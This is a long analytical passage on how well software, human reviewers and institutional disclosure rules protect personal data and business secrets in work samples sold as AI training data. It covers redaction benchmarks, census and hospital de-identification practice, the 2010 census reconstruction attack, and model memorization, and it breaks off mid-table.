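The simplest method is pattern matching, in which a program flags any text that fits the shape of an identifier, such as the nine digits and two hyphens of a US Social Security number. Some programs also check whether the last digit of a possible credit card number matches the value calculated from the others, which lets them ignore most 16-digit serial numbers. Patterns miss anything without a fixed shape, including most names. Neamatullah and colleagues' 2008 program for medical notes combined patterns with look-up tables and simple rules.

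Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on text in which people have labelled the names, places and organisations. The model classifies each word partly by its neighbours, so it can flag "Brindle" as a company even if no list contains it. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a tool that applies patterns first, then entity recognition, then a second small model for doubtful cases. On 1,060 artificial chatbot queries, patterns alone found 49 percent of the identifiers, the first two stages found 95 percent, and all three found 97 percent. Jathanna tuned the tool on the same queries, so it would probably find a smaller share in other text.

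A large language model can work from instructions instead of fixed categories. Anthropic publishes a prompt that tells a model to replace all personal information with "XXX". A more ambitious method has the model list everything in the text that breaks a given policy, then rewrite each item in vaguer wording, such as "the employee" for a name. The user can repeat these steps on the output. Rewriting is the only one of these methods that could deal with the pricing memo's warning about frozen stock, which contains no name or number that would identify anyone. But rewriting can also remove harmless material or add claims that were not in the original.

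Many tools replace sensitive text with a visible tag such as "[PERSON]". Others use a surrogate, such as a false name, and usually repeat it each time the original appears. If a tool that uses surrogates misses a real name, a reader can't easily tell it from the false names around it. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* cites an estimate that surrogates hide about 70 percent of the missed identifiers in clinical notes from human readers.

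### How often people remain identifiable

Most tests of redaction tools measure recall, which counts a missed birth date the same as a missed gender, although the birth date helps an attacker far more. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how often an attacker could still identify the person. The researchers drew 100 profiles from US census data, each with five indirect identifiers, such as occupation, state and date of birth, and added one invented direct identifier to each, such as a phone number. GPT-4.1 then wrote a medical conversation, a chatbot exchange or a meeting transcript around each profile.

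The researchers ran 12 tools on these texts and had GPT-4.1 guess the details from what was left. They counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered the direct identifier, or if the indirect ones it recovered gave more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person out of the US population. They wrote each text in three versions, with the details in standard form, in an unusual form such as slang or odd formatting, or only implied. (The implied version left out the direct identifiers.)

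| Tool | Standard form | Unusual form | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No redaction | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the same prompt | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| Presidio, Microsoft's free tool | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Average of all 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

Azure led partly because it deleted too much, including material that was not sensitive. GPT-4.1 left far more of the text intact. When details were in standard form, most tools removed the direct identifiers, and the attacker used the indirect ones to succeed. The simpler tools began to miss direct identifiers too when the details were in unusual forms.

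These rates are close to a worst case, because the researchers chose people whose five details made them nearly unique. An ordinary person would be harder to find. But the attacker could not search the web, unlike the AI agents in the re-identification studies.

Presidio protected people much less in Spanish and Chinese than in English. In a smaller test with 50 texts in each language, the attacker re-identified 48 percent of people in English after Presidio had redacted the text, 88 percent in Spanish and 86 percent in Chinese. Azure and GPT-4.1 did about equally well in all three languages. A contributor who writes in Spanish but follows advice written for English speakers may therefore get much less protection from the same free tool.

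The most useful result for work samples comes from a method in which one model tries to guess personal details and another rewrites the text until the guesses fail. When the researchers gave it the exact list of details to protect, the attacker re-identified only 2 percent of people from texts in standard form. The figure was 44 percent when the list had a random five of the 15 details, and 56 percent with Presidio's general list. The method works well if the user knows what to hide, but an analyst who could list the bank's secrets that precisely would already have done the hardest part of the redaction.

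### Removing what a policy forbids

RAT-Bench measures risks to people. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) comes closer to testing whether tools protect company secrets. It gives each tool a text and a written security policy, then checks whether a reader can still infer information the policy forbids disclosing.

They collected 514 texts: 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state and 36 student essays. A language model broke the texts into 8,053 propositions, each a single fact that a reader could state or infer, and drafted policies to cover the sensitive ones. Two people reviewed and corrected its work, which left 187 policies. Some are narrow, such as keeping instructors' names confidential, and others cover all internal financial information or business strategy. In one email, an Enron employee looks for a loan to build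 a 134-unit apartment complex without giving personal guarantees. The propositions include the location, the closing date and the idea of using a "forward commitment" to reduce the investors' own contribution. Apart from the names, these are the kinds of detail a credit memo contains.

After redaction, GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each proposition could still be inferred. The two resulting scores are the share of forbidden information removed and the share of permitted information kept.

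| Redaction | Forbidden information removed | Permitted information kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, masking words | 39% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, rewriting once | 60% | 69% |
| GPT-5, rewriting once | 72% | 49% |
| GPT-5-mini, rewriting twice | 81% | 38% |
| The researchers, by hand, lightest version | 63% | 85% |
| The researchers, by hand, strictest version | 73% | 58% |

Masking removed less than half of the forbidden information with 10 of the 11 models and 52 percent with the other one. Rewriting removed more, but it also removed much of what a buyer would want. In one example, an email recommending a colleague for an award mentioned a pipeline explosion and the size of the trading desk's positions. GPT-4.1-mini changed these to "operational challenges" and "the scope of the team's responsibilities", phrases that would teach a model very little about energy trading.

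The researchers' own redactions kept far more of the permitted information than any tool did, while removing about as much of the forbidden information. The researchers knew the policies and propositions in advance, so their scores are better read as an upper limit on what a contributor would achieve. Even their strictest version left about a quarter of the forbidden information inferable.

The scores depend heavily on the judge. When GPT-5 replaced the original judge in scoring the texts that GPT-4.1 had masked, the share of forbidden information removed rose from 36 to 87 percent and the share of permitted information kept fell from 82 to 37 percent. GPT-5 seems too strict, since masking some words is unlikely to have destroyed most of the harmless content. The original judge also did well when checked against the annotated propositions, with error rates below 3 percent. Rewriting removed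 more than masking whichever model judged, so that comparison is more reliable than any single percentage.

RedacBench is still easier than a contributor's task in one important way, because the researchers derived its policies from the texts the tools had to redact, so each policy fitted its text closely. The analyst with the pricing memo may have no written policy, or one that reads only "confidential information". The benchmark also uses plain text, mostly emails, so its scores don't show whether a tool can find a pricing method in a spreadsheet's formulas.

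### How much usefulness survives

Removing names seems to reduce model performance very little. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained models to predict from a European Court of Human Rights case whether the court had found a violation, then tested them on redacted cases. The cases averaged about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 86 names, dates, places and organisations. The strongest model scored 0.86 on the original text, 0.86 when the software replaced these details with tags such as "[PERSON]", and 0.84 when it replaced them all with "XXXX". No model's score fell by more than about 0.03 with any kind of masking.

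Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* that accuracy in assigning diagnosis codes to clinical documents changed by at most one point, whether they used surrogates or redaction. They work for a company, Custodian Labs, but their finding agrees with Redakto's.

Both tests favor redaction, because a patient's name carries no information about the diagnosis and because sorting documents into categories is much easier than writing them. Neither test removed the reasoning or the figures, which an analyst protecting the bank's loan-pricing formula would have to do. RedacBench is a better guide to that case, and there the tools that removed the most forbidden information also lost more than half of the other information.

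### Surrogates or visible tags

Jathanna compared surrogates with Presidio's tags on 1,123 artificial queries. On an automated measure of similarity in meaning, the surrogate versions scored 95 percent and the tagged versions 82 percent. This is unsurprising, because "Ashley Wise" fits a sentence better than "[PERSON]". The higher score doesn't show that a chatbot would give better answers, and Jathanna leaves that test to future work.

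In a trial of 100 queries containing 196 pieces of personal data, Jathanna also asked Claude Haiku to recover the originals. It recovered none from the surrogate versions and three from the tagged ones, a person's name and two places. The trial is too small to settle which method is safer, because if they were equally safe, all three recoveries would still fall on the tagged side about one time in eight. But the result is plausible, since a random false name contains no information about the real one.

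Real attackers would probably look for names the tool missed. *The Text Beside the Image* (2026) notes that published attacks on text with surrogates work this way, and that attackers can run their own name detector on the released file. Using the same surrogate throughout can help them. Suppose the software changes three of the pricing memo's four mentions of Brindle to "Halden" and misses the fourth. A reader then sees two names for what is clearly one borrower, and the name that appears once is probably the real one. Changing the surrogate each time would hide the missed name better but make the memo confusing to read and to train on.

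Surrogate company names carry an extra risk because they may match real companies. If a distributor called Halden exists, a reader may conclude that it is paying a high rate and depends on one customer. The software could check invented names against company registers, although private firms' trading names are hard to cover completely.

### What OpenAI's filter covers

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model for masking sensitive text (Bloomberg Tax, *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data*, 2026). It labels a whole passage at once, without generating text, and can run on a laptop. Its eight categories are people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and "secrets". A contributor could easily misread "secrets", which means passwords, access keys and similar credentials. No category covers prices,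 methods or company names.

OpenAI's announcement includes a sample email about a product launch. The filter masks the names, contact details, file number and launch date, but leaves the references to a "Q2 rollout" and a coming launch. An employer would want the launch date masked, but the date category is meant for dates that identify a person, so the filter can't be relied on to mask other launch dates. A sales forecast in the same email would not fit any of the filter's categories.

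The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2026) reports that the filter found 98 percent of the personal data in a large artificial dataset. It found only 80 percent in artificial legal questions and medical consultations, and more than half of what it marked there was wrong by that dataset's labels. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the filter on 32 datasets. It found 49 percent of the personal information in English financial documents, because it caught account numbers but missed details such as employers' names and descriptions of benefits. Uppala counted only exact matches, a stricter standard than OpenAI's. On the same test, Presidio did clearly worse and GPT-4o only slightly better.

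De Bourcy and colleagues also list weaknesses that matter for office files. The filter can miss initials, so it might leave in "BFF" where a careful reader would have removed "Brindle Frozen Foods". It also handles code names poorly. If a text says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number later, recall falls as the distance between the two grows.

OpenAI states that the filter is not an anonymization tool and recommends human review for legal, medical and financial text. Training the filter on a tenth of the training examples from the legal and medical dataset raised both recall and precision to 96 percent. A vendor could also train a version to recognise margins or pricing rules, but people who know which ones are secret would have to label the examples.

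In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media that contractors read real ChatGPT conversations to rate the chatbot's replies. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs the conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. Some of the conversations Cox saw contained personal information, and some came with a summary of what the user had previously asked about. The article does not mention work samples, so it is not evidence that OpenAI filters them the same way.

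### What Mercor promises companies

Mercor also buys data directly from companies. Its *Your enterprise data can advance frontier AI* describes a service that connects to a company's messaging, email, document, code and finance systems and copies what the company has chosen to include. Software then uses pattern matching and generative AI to mask more than 60 types of identifier while "preserving business context and structure". Mercor says the masking is irreversible and that its engineers do not manually review the data.

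The claim of irreversibility may well be true in a narrow sense, because once software has replaced "Brindle" with a random token and destroyed the key, nobody can compute the name from the token. But the attackers in RAT-Bench didn't need to reverse anything, because they worked from the details left in the text. In a company's files, many of those details are the business context that Mercor promises to keep. The number of identifier types is a poor guide to safety, because a tool can cover 60 types and still miss a fifth of the mentions. Mercor's page gives no error rate, so outsiders can't compare its pipeline with the tools in the benchmarks.

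Mercor also says the output contains no personal data and therefore falls outside most personal data regulations. Under EU law, however, data is still personal if someone could reasonably use it to identify a person, even indirectly. The RAT-Bench results make it doubtful that an automated pipeline would always meet this standard, although Mercor's may be better than the tools tested.

The service avoids one problem with individual contributors, because the company itself agrees to the sale and chooses which systems to include. A bank that sells its own pricing method has made a commercial decision, but its borrowers and employees had no such choice, and masking is their main protection.

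### Where the original file goes

A contributor who pastes a file into an online chatbot to redact it sends out the unredacted version. Jathanna makes the same criticism of the cloud redaction services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The alternative is a tool that runs on the contributor's own computer, such as Presidio, Privacy Filter or SurrogateShield. An organisation can also install Redakto on its own machines, but Redakto's public website would again receive the original.

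Tools that run locally are usually weaker. Azure and GPT-4.1, the two best performers in RAT-Bench on details in standard form, both run on a provider's servers. The gap was smaller in RedacBench. Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough for many laptops, removed 76 percent of the forbidden information after two rounds of rewriting and kept 44 percent of the rest, almost the same as GPT-4.1. Installation may be the bigger obstacle. People normally run Privacy Filter by typing commands, which many bankers and lawyers have never done. A vendor could solve this by building a local tool into its upload page.

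### People and software together

Software and people make different mistakes, which is the best argument for using both. A program finds dates as easily in the last paragraph as in the first, while the analyst knows that the two bad loans in the pricing memo were never public. *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* describes a tool tuned to miss as little as possible. It caught 98 percent of the confidential words in 220 hospital discharge summaries, matching or exceeding two human reviewers, but 38 percent of what it removed was harmless. A person could restore the harmless words, which is easier than searching for missed ones.

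Hospitals already combine automated and human redaction. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes software that finds identifiers with patterns and entity recognition and replaces them with surrogates. People then check the results. In the OpenDeID project on Australian pathology reports, annotators saved time when software marked the text first, but the benefit depended on the software, and poor markings could lower quality and leave more work to correct.

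The main danger is that people stop looking for secrets the tool missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias and notes that users of older automated systems, such as those in aviation, overlooked problems the system had failed to flag. It also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Redaction seems especially prone to automation bias because a missed passage looks the same as a safe one. Contributors paid by the page also have a reason to avoid the effort of checking.

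People who over-rely on AI assistance can still benefit from it overall. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases against a set of requirements with an AI assistant's help. They accepted some wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from following correct advice than they lost from following wrong advice. However, they had a list of what to check, which a contributor looking for trade secrets does not have.

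The study closest to a contributor's situation is *Rescriber* (2024), in which people used a tool's suggestions to remove unnecessary detail from chatbot prompts. Each participant worked on three prompts supplied by the researchers and one of their own. Participants removed about twice as much when the tool ran on GPT-4o as when it ran on a small open model. This suggests that the result depended heavily on what the tool pointed out, although people may rely on a tool less when they are working on text they know well.

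Suppose, using mostly invented numbers, that a file contains 40 identifiers and ten business secrets. An analyst working alone misses 19 percent of the identifiers, like the average MIT doctor, and half of the secrets. The software misses 5 percent of the identifiers and all of the secrets.

| Who redacts | Identifiers left | Business secrets left |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 7.6 | 5 |
| Software alone | 2 | 10 |
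| Both, with the analyst as careful as before and independent errors | 0.4 | 5 |
| Both, with the analyst skimming because the software has already run | 2 | 8 |

In the last case, the file contains fewer sensitive items than if the analyst had worked alone, but more of the bank's secrets. A vendor that tested only for names and account numbers would record an improvement. No published study seems to have measured the combined effect on company secrets, so the size of the gain or loss is unknown.

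The risk might be lower if the analyst marks the business secrets before seeing the software's results, because they won't see highlighted names and assume the job is done. The software can then search for every remaining copy of each name, which people do badly. This would take longer than accepting the software's version, and under the current terms the vendor would not pay for the extra time.

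## How statistical agencies and hospitals control disclosure

A contributor decides alone, often in minutes, what to remove from a file. Statistical agencies and hospitals also release information drawn from confidential records, but they have written rules, trained reviewers and legal duties. The rules for business statistics are the most relevant to work samples, because the secrets they protect belong to firms.

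### When a total exposes one firm

The US Census Bureau asks companies for their sales, payroll and other figures, then publishes totals by industry and area. The law forbids it to publish anything that would let a reader identify one company's data. If only one frozen-food distributor operates in a region, the regional total is that distributor's sales. If there are two, each can subtract its own sales and learn the other's. Agencies therefore publish a total only if it covers a minimum number of firms, commonly three.

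A published total that covers three or more firms can still let one firm closely estimate another's sales. Suppose a region's distributors sell a total of $1,000 million a year. Firm A sells $700 million, firm B sells $270 million, and the small firms sell the other $30 million. B can subtract its own sales from the total and conclude that A sells at most $730 million, about 4 percent above the true figure.

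Agencies have two main rules for such cases. Under the dominance rule, they withhold a total if the largest *n* firms account for more than *k* percent of it. A 1989 policy of the US Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service barred publishing a total if one respondent accounted for 60 percent or more of it, unless that respondent gave written permission. Firm A has 70 percent, so the service would have had to withhold this total or get A's permission.

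The p-percent rule, which Wang (2015) describes in slides on the Census Bureau's five-yearly survey of businesses, looks at what is left after removing the two largest firms. If *T* is the total, *L* the largest firm's figure and *S* the second largest, the agency withholds the total when

*T* − *L* − *S* < (*p*/100) × *L*

With *p* set at 10, the agency withholds the total in the example because the remainder, 30, is less than 10% of A's sales, 70.

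Testing this one pair of firms is enough. When one firm estimates another by subtraction, its error equals the combined sales of everyone else, and that sum is smallest when the two firms are the largest ones. As a percentage, the error is smallest when the target is the largest firm of all. If B can't get within 10 percent of A, then no firm can get within 10 percent of any other by subtraction alone. (A firm that already knows roughly what the small firms sell could do better, and a variant of the rule allows for that.)

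The two rules can disagree, as these invented markets show.

| | Largest firm | Second largest | All others | Share of the top two | Second firm's error about the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market 1 | 480 | 460 | 60 | 94% | 12.5% |
| Market 2 | 850 | 70 | 80 | 92% | 9.4% |

A dominance rule that limits the top two firms to 93 percent of the total would withhold the total for Market 1 and publish it for Market 2, although the largest firm in Market 2 is more exposed. The p-percent rule with *p* at 10 would withhold the total for Market 2 and publish it for Market 1. In 1994, a US federal committee recommended that agencies move from dominance rules to the p-percent rule or its variant. It also advised them to keep the value of *p* secret, because a reader who knew it could narrow down a withheld total.

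### Why other figures have to go too

Withholding one figure from a table does little to protect it if a reader can calculate it from the other figures. The invented table below is in millions of dollars, and the agency needs to protect only the North's frozen-food sales of 1,000. "D" marks a withheld figure, as in Census Bureau tables.

| Region | Frozen | Fresh | Dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
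| North | D | D | 900 | 4,900 |
| South | D | D | 1,100 | 5,100 |
| East | 1,800 | 2,000 | 700 | 4,500 |
| Total | 5,200 | 6,600 | 2,700 | 14,500 |

If the agency withheld only the North's frozen sales, a reader could calculate them by subtracting the fresh and dry figures from the regional total. So the agency also withholds the North's fresh sales. A reader could still calculate those from the "Fresh" column, so it withholds the South's fresh sales too. It then withholds the South's frozen sales, because otherwise a reader could calculate the South's fresh sales from the South's row. The agency ends up withholding four figures to protect one, and a reader can work out only that the North's frozen sales are between zero and 3,400.

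The Census Bureau calls the extra withheld cells complementary suppressions. It does not treat the number of establishments as confidential, so it can publish that count even where it withholds sales. According to Wang, the survey covers 18 sectors with about a million primary suppressions in each. That is too many to handle by hand, and the Bureau has used software for the task for more than 40 years. The Census Bureau's *About Data Privacy on Business & the Economy* explains that programs and analysts check that the suppressions are correct before release.

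### Who reviews a release

Most of what agencies release is harder to judge than a table of sales, so they also rely on human reviewers. In 2023 NIST, the US government's standards institute, published the main US guidance on removing identifying information from agencies' datasets. It recommends that each agency set up a disclosure review board with a written charter. Members should include lawyers, technical and privacy specialists, representatives of the data's users, and sometimes members of the public from the groups the data describe. In 2022 the Census Bureau's board had 12 voting members from the bureau's policy, communications, disclosure and statistical divisions.

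Anyone who wants to release a dataset applies to the board in writing. The application describes the data, the method of protection and the result. The board may also ask for an estimate of the re-identification risk and a plan for responding to a successful attack. The board keeps the applications. NIST tells agencies to judge each release alongside earlier ones and to assume they can never recall what they publish.

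Outside researchers face a similar check. Those who use confidential data in the Census Bureau's secure centres must file a disclosure request. The bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2021), a handbook for these researchers, tells them to consult the centre's administrator "early and often" while preparing the request. At some British data services, two trained staff members check every output before a researcher can take it away. A Census Bureau employee who unlawfully discloses confidential data can face up to five years in prison.

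NIST also advises against de-identifying data in ordinary office software such as a spreadsheet, because people then tend to delete the sensitive columns and search by hand for individual cells to remove. The result can look safe and still carry "significant disclosure risks". Contributors usually redact their work samples in much the same way.

### The motivated intruder

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, recommends asking whether a "motivated intruder" could identify anyone in the data. This imagined intruder is reasonably competent but starts with no inside knowledge. They search the internet, libraries and public registers, and may question people who could know something. The test does not assume that they have specialist skills, hack into computers or break the law.

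An organisation can run the test as a thought experiment, or ask someone to play the intruder and see how far they get. Using a real person is more informative because reviewers tend to underestimate what a patient searcher can find. It also works better on free text than a count or a formula does, because the intruder can use any clue on the page.

The imaginary intruder, however, is too weak a test for a work sample. The person most likely to recognise Brindle in the credit memo is a rival lender in the same region, who has the specialist knowledge that the imaginary intruder lacks.

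### Two routes for health records

US health privacy rules give hospitals two ways to make a record safe enough to share. Under one, called Safe Harbor, the hospital removes all 18 kinds of identifier listed in the rules. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, account and medical record numbers, full-face photographs, most places smaller than a state, and all parts of dates except the year. The last kind is any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

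That last condition matters most for free text. The US health department's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) gives examples of hospitals that would fail it. John D. Cook, who writes on data privacy, discusses a record that gives the patient's occupation as former president of a state university. Occupation is not one of the 18 identifiers, and software that removes names would leave it in, but anyone who knows the state could narrow the patient down to a few people.

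The other route is expert determination. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify the patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the methods and results. NIST suggests that other agencies adopt similar wording. The expert can allow details that the list forbids, such as exact dates, if the recipients are few and trustworthy. The expert can also require more cuts than the list does.

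HHS has acknowledged that some risk of identifying patients remains under either route, although very few people were identified in the government's test of records prepared to this standard.

An analyst could not easily follow either route with the credit memo. The analyst would find it hard to meet the actual-knowledge condition honestly, because they know the client and can probably think of a competitor who would recognise the client from the memo. Expert determination depends on knowing who will receive the file, but the analyst cannot know whether it will go to a few graders or into a published test set.

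### The Census Bureau attacks its own data

In 2019 the Census Bureau reported that its protections for the 2010 census had failed. It had published more than 150 billion statistics from that census, many of them for individual census blocks. Blocks are the smallest areas the Bureau uses, and some have only one resident. The Bureau had swapped some households between places before compiling the tables, and it relied on the totals to hide individuals. It was much stricter with samples of individual records, which covered only a tenth of the population and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

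*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) describes the attack in full. A block in Yankton, South Dakota, shows how it works. One table shows that the block has a single resident, who is white. Another shows that the resident is male and aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. Combining the counts in these tables produces a record of one man. For larger blocks, the researchers treated each count in 34 of the 180 sets of tables as an equation and used software to find a set of people that satisfied all the equations.

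The counts determined everyone's sex and age group exactly, so only race and ethnicity could be in doubt. In 70 percent of blocks, with 97 million residents, only one set of records fitted the tables, which an attacker can confirm without seeing any confidential data. Nationwide, at most about 20 percent of the reconstructed records could be wrong.

The records had no names, so the researchers matched them by block, sex and age to commercial databases from around 2010. This attached a race and ethnicity to 166 million named people, correctly for 68 million. The abstract of the 2023 paper focuses on 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one on their block and who were each the only person there of their sex and age group. It reports 95 percent accuracy for this group, but the attack did not link all of them to names. With a nearly perfect list of names, it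 linked 2.42 million of the 3.36 million and was right about 2.30 million. With the commercial data, it was right about 560,000.

### The dispute over what the attack shows

Several researchers replied that the Bureau's matches were mostly due to chance. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, pointed out that the Bureau had not compared its results with random guessing. An earlier version of the attack had matched 46.5 percent of reconstructed people to a real person on the same block with the same age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper invented people by drawing ages and sexes at random and giving each person the most common race and ethnicity on the block. They estimated that 40.9 percent would match. The Bureau's method did far better than random guessing in blocks with fewer than ten people, where it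 matched about 20 percent, while random guessing matched age and sex alone only 2.6 percent of the time.

Muralidhar argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (2022) that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables and that each attaches different identities to the records. Francis described the attack in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) as little more than inferring race and ethnicity from a person's name, age, sex and address.

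The critics were right about the headline numbers. Abowd and colleagues' own results show that guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each block would have been right for 76 million people, more than the 68 million the attack got right. But Muralidhar's objection does not hold for the 97 million people in blocks with only one possible reconstruction. Jarmin and colleagues (2023) also reported in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* that the critic's analysis gave results similar to the Bureau's once they had corrected its mathematics.

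The useful comparison is for people who differ from their neighbours, because guesses based on the neighbours are nearly always wrong for them. The table gives the share of correct guesses for the same group of 3.36 million people. The last two rows show the results when other protections are applied to the 2010 data.

| How the attacker guesses race and ethnicity | With commercial data | With a nearly perfect list |
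|---|---|---|
| Most common on the block | 3% | 3% |
| At random, in proportion to the block's residents | 21% | 20% |
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 95% | 95% |
| Reconstruction after swapping half of all households | 76% | 78% |
| Reconstruction after the 2020 census's protections | 22% | 22% |

This is strong evidence that the tables revealed some people's answers, but it is less clear how much harm that did. Ruggles and Van Riper argue that basic census answers are not very sensitive and that outsiders can often find them elsewhere. Abowd and colleagues reply that they used race only as an illustration, and that other tables could expose facts such as a same-sex marriage or an adopted child. In *When Privacy Protection Goes Wrong*, Ruggles (2024) still rejects the Bureau's case for its 2020 method, which added random noise to the counts under a mathematical limit called differential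 privacy.

### What agencies may do now

The critics' concern about accuracy has since become policy. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding random noise to any statistics from the Census Bureau or the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Agencies must now prefer coarsening (rounding figures, grouping them or giving ranges) and may withhold figures only as a last resort.

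The change affects business data less than population data. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) notes that most economic indicators already relied on withholding figures, although the Bureau has to find a new method for its counts of local businesses. The paper presents the order as a positive shift towards accuracy. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) had been ready to add noise to its company data but switched to grouping and rounding.

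Data users are less pleased with the order. *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users, warns that the order could lead to less privacy, less usable data or both, and reports an indefinite delay to one of the Bureau's main annual surveys. Johnson and Bowen argue in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves review back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient. If Abowd and colleagues are right that the alternatives either fail to protect people or remove too much detail, the Bureau will have to publish much less about small places or accept a higher risk of disclosure.

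### How redaction by a contributor compares

| | Statistical agency | Hospital | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Staff and a disclosure review board | The hospital, sometimes relying on an expert | The contributor, alone |
| By what rule | Minimum counts, the dominance or p-percent rule, and the board's policies | Removal of 18 identifiers with no actual knowledge of remaining risk, or an expert's finding of "very small" risk | A general instruction to remove personal and confidential material |
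| Who checks | Software, analysts and the board | The expert, on one route; on the other, whoever the hospital chooses | The vendor's reviewers, mostly for quality and eligibility |
| Whether anyone attempts an attack | Sometimes, as with the 2010 census | Not required, though researchers have tested some records | Vendors have not published any such test |
| What records remain | Applications and decisions | The expert's methods and results | None that the public terms require |
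| Who is liable | The agency, and staff personally | The hospital | The contributor, and possibly the vendor or developer |

The table describes what the institutions are supposed to do, so it makes them look slightly better than they are. The 2010 census had trained staff and written rules, and the flaw still went unreported for most of a decade. Because the Census Bureau had kept the original records, it could measure exactly what it had disclosed, which a vendor that never receives the original file cannot do.

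### Which practices would work on free text

The number-based rules work poorly on expert work samples. Every figure about Brindle in the credit memo comes from one firm, so a rule requiring at least three firms behind each figure would remove them all. An agency could publish average loan margins across many borrowers, but a list of averages would not serve as a credit memo. Applying the p-percent rule also requires the figures of all the other firms, which the analyst does not have.

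The reasoning behind complementary suppression transfers well to work samples. After blanking a figure, the analyst should check whether the remaining ones add up to it, as the grid rate and adjustments in the pricing memo add up to the final rate. In linked files, the missing number may be in another document. Software could search for such sums more reliably than a person, especially in spreadsheets, where the formulas show which cells depend on each other.

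Coarsening figures also works. "$41 million" can become "between $25 million and $50 million", although any ratio in the memo then becomes approximate too. The Commerce Department's objection to random noise applies less strongly to training data. False census counts do harm because people use them to draw voting districts, but a model learning to write credit memos needs figures that are consistent with each other, even if they are false. This favours replacing real figures with surrogates, although surrogates do not hide a pricing method.

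Vendors could easily adopt the written application by asking each contributor to state who owns the file, whom it describes besides the client, what they removed and why the remainder is safe. The form would leave a record and might make some contributors realise that they lack permission to sell. It would also be evidence against contributors in a dispute with their employer, so some would answer vaguely or not at all.

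A vendor could run an intruder test on the redacted files itself. In Lermen and colleagues' experiment, an AI agent's search for one person cost less than Handshake offered American contributors for one page. But only the contributor could confirm whether the agent had named the right company, and a contributor who would lose the fee if the agent guessed correctly has a reason to deny it. The test would also miss the pricing method and the warning about frozen stock, because neither depends on the client's name.

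A vendor can judge each release alongside earlier ones better than any contributor can, because it can see whether other contributors have already sold files about the same client. No vendor says in its public terms that it does this.

An expert's judgment would suit business secrets better than a fixed list, but it is expensive for free text. An expert can approve one method for a million rows of a table because every row has the same fields, but every memo is different. At $100 an hour, spending ten minutes on each document in a fifty-document case would cost about $833, most of what Handshake offered for the whole case. The expert would also need to see the original, which a hospital can allow for its own records but the bank has not allowed for the memo.

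## What a model retains from the documents it is trained on

If the analyst, the software and the vendor's reviewers all miss a secret in the Brindle pricing memo, the developer may train a model on it, and people who use the model may later extract it. The likelihood depends on how often the passage appears in the training data, how large the model is and how much the person asking already knows. This risk doesn't apply to a file that the developer uses only for testing.

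During training, a language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. General patterns of English are enough to predict "dollar" after "30 cents on the", but not to predict that the bank recovered 30 cents rather than 45, so the model can predict that figure reliably only by storing it. In theory, a model could minimise its training errors by storing everything, but training sets are far too large for that, so models store only some passages.

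### Measuring what a model has stored

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, which is a fact about a model's weights, from extraction, which is a fact about its output. A model may have memorized a passage that nobody has managed to extract, so a failed attempt to extract it is weak evidence that the passage isn't in the weights.

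In the usual test, researchers give the model 50 consecutive tokens from the training data and count a success if it produces the next 50 (about 37 words) exactly. Cooper defends the 50-token minimum because shorter matches may be coincidences, and each extra word makes a coincidence much less likely.

The test rarely raises false alarms, but it is bad at finding short secrets. The pricing memo's rule for borrowers that depend on one customer is only 16 words long, so a model could repeat the whole rule to a rival bank without the test detecting it.

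Exposure is a better measure for short secrets. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a thesis on memorization in medical models, describes how it works. Researchers plant an invented secret in the training data, such as a false account number, and train the model. They then rank every possible value by how likely the model considers it. If *R* is the set of possible values and *r* is the planted one,

exposure(*r*) = log₂ |*R*| − log₂ rank(*r*)

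A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure in bits |
|---|---|
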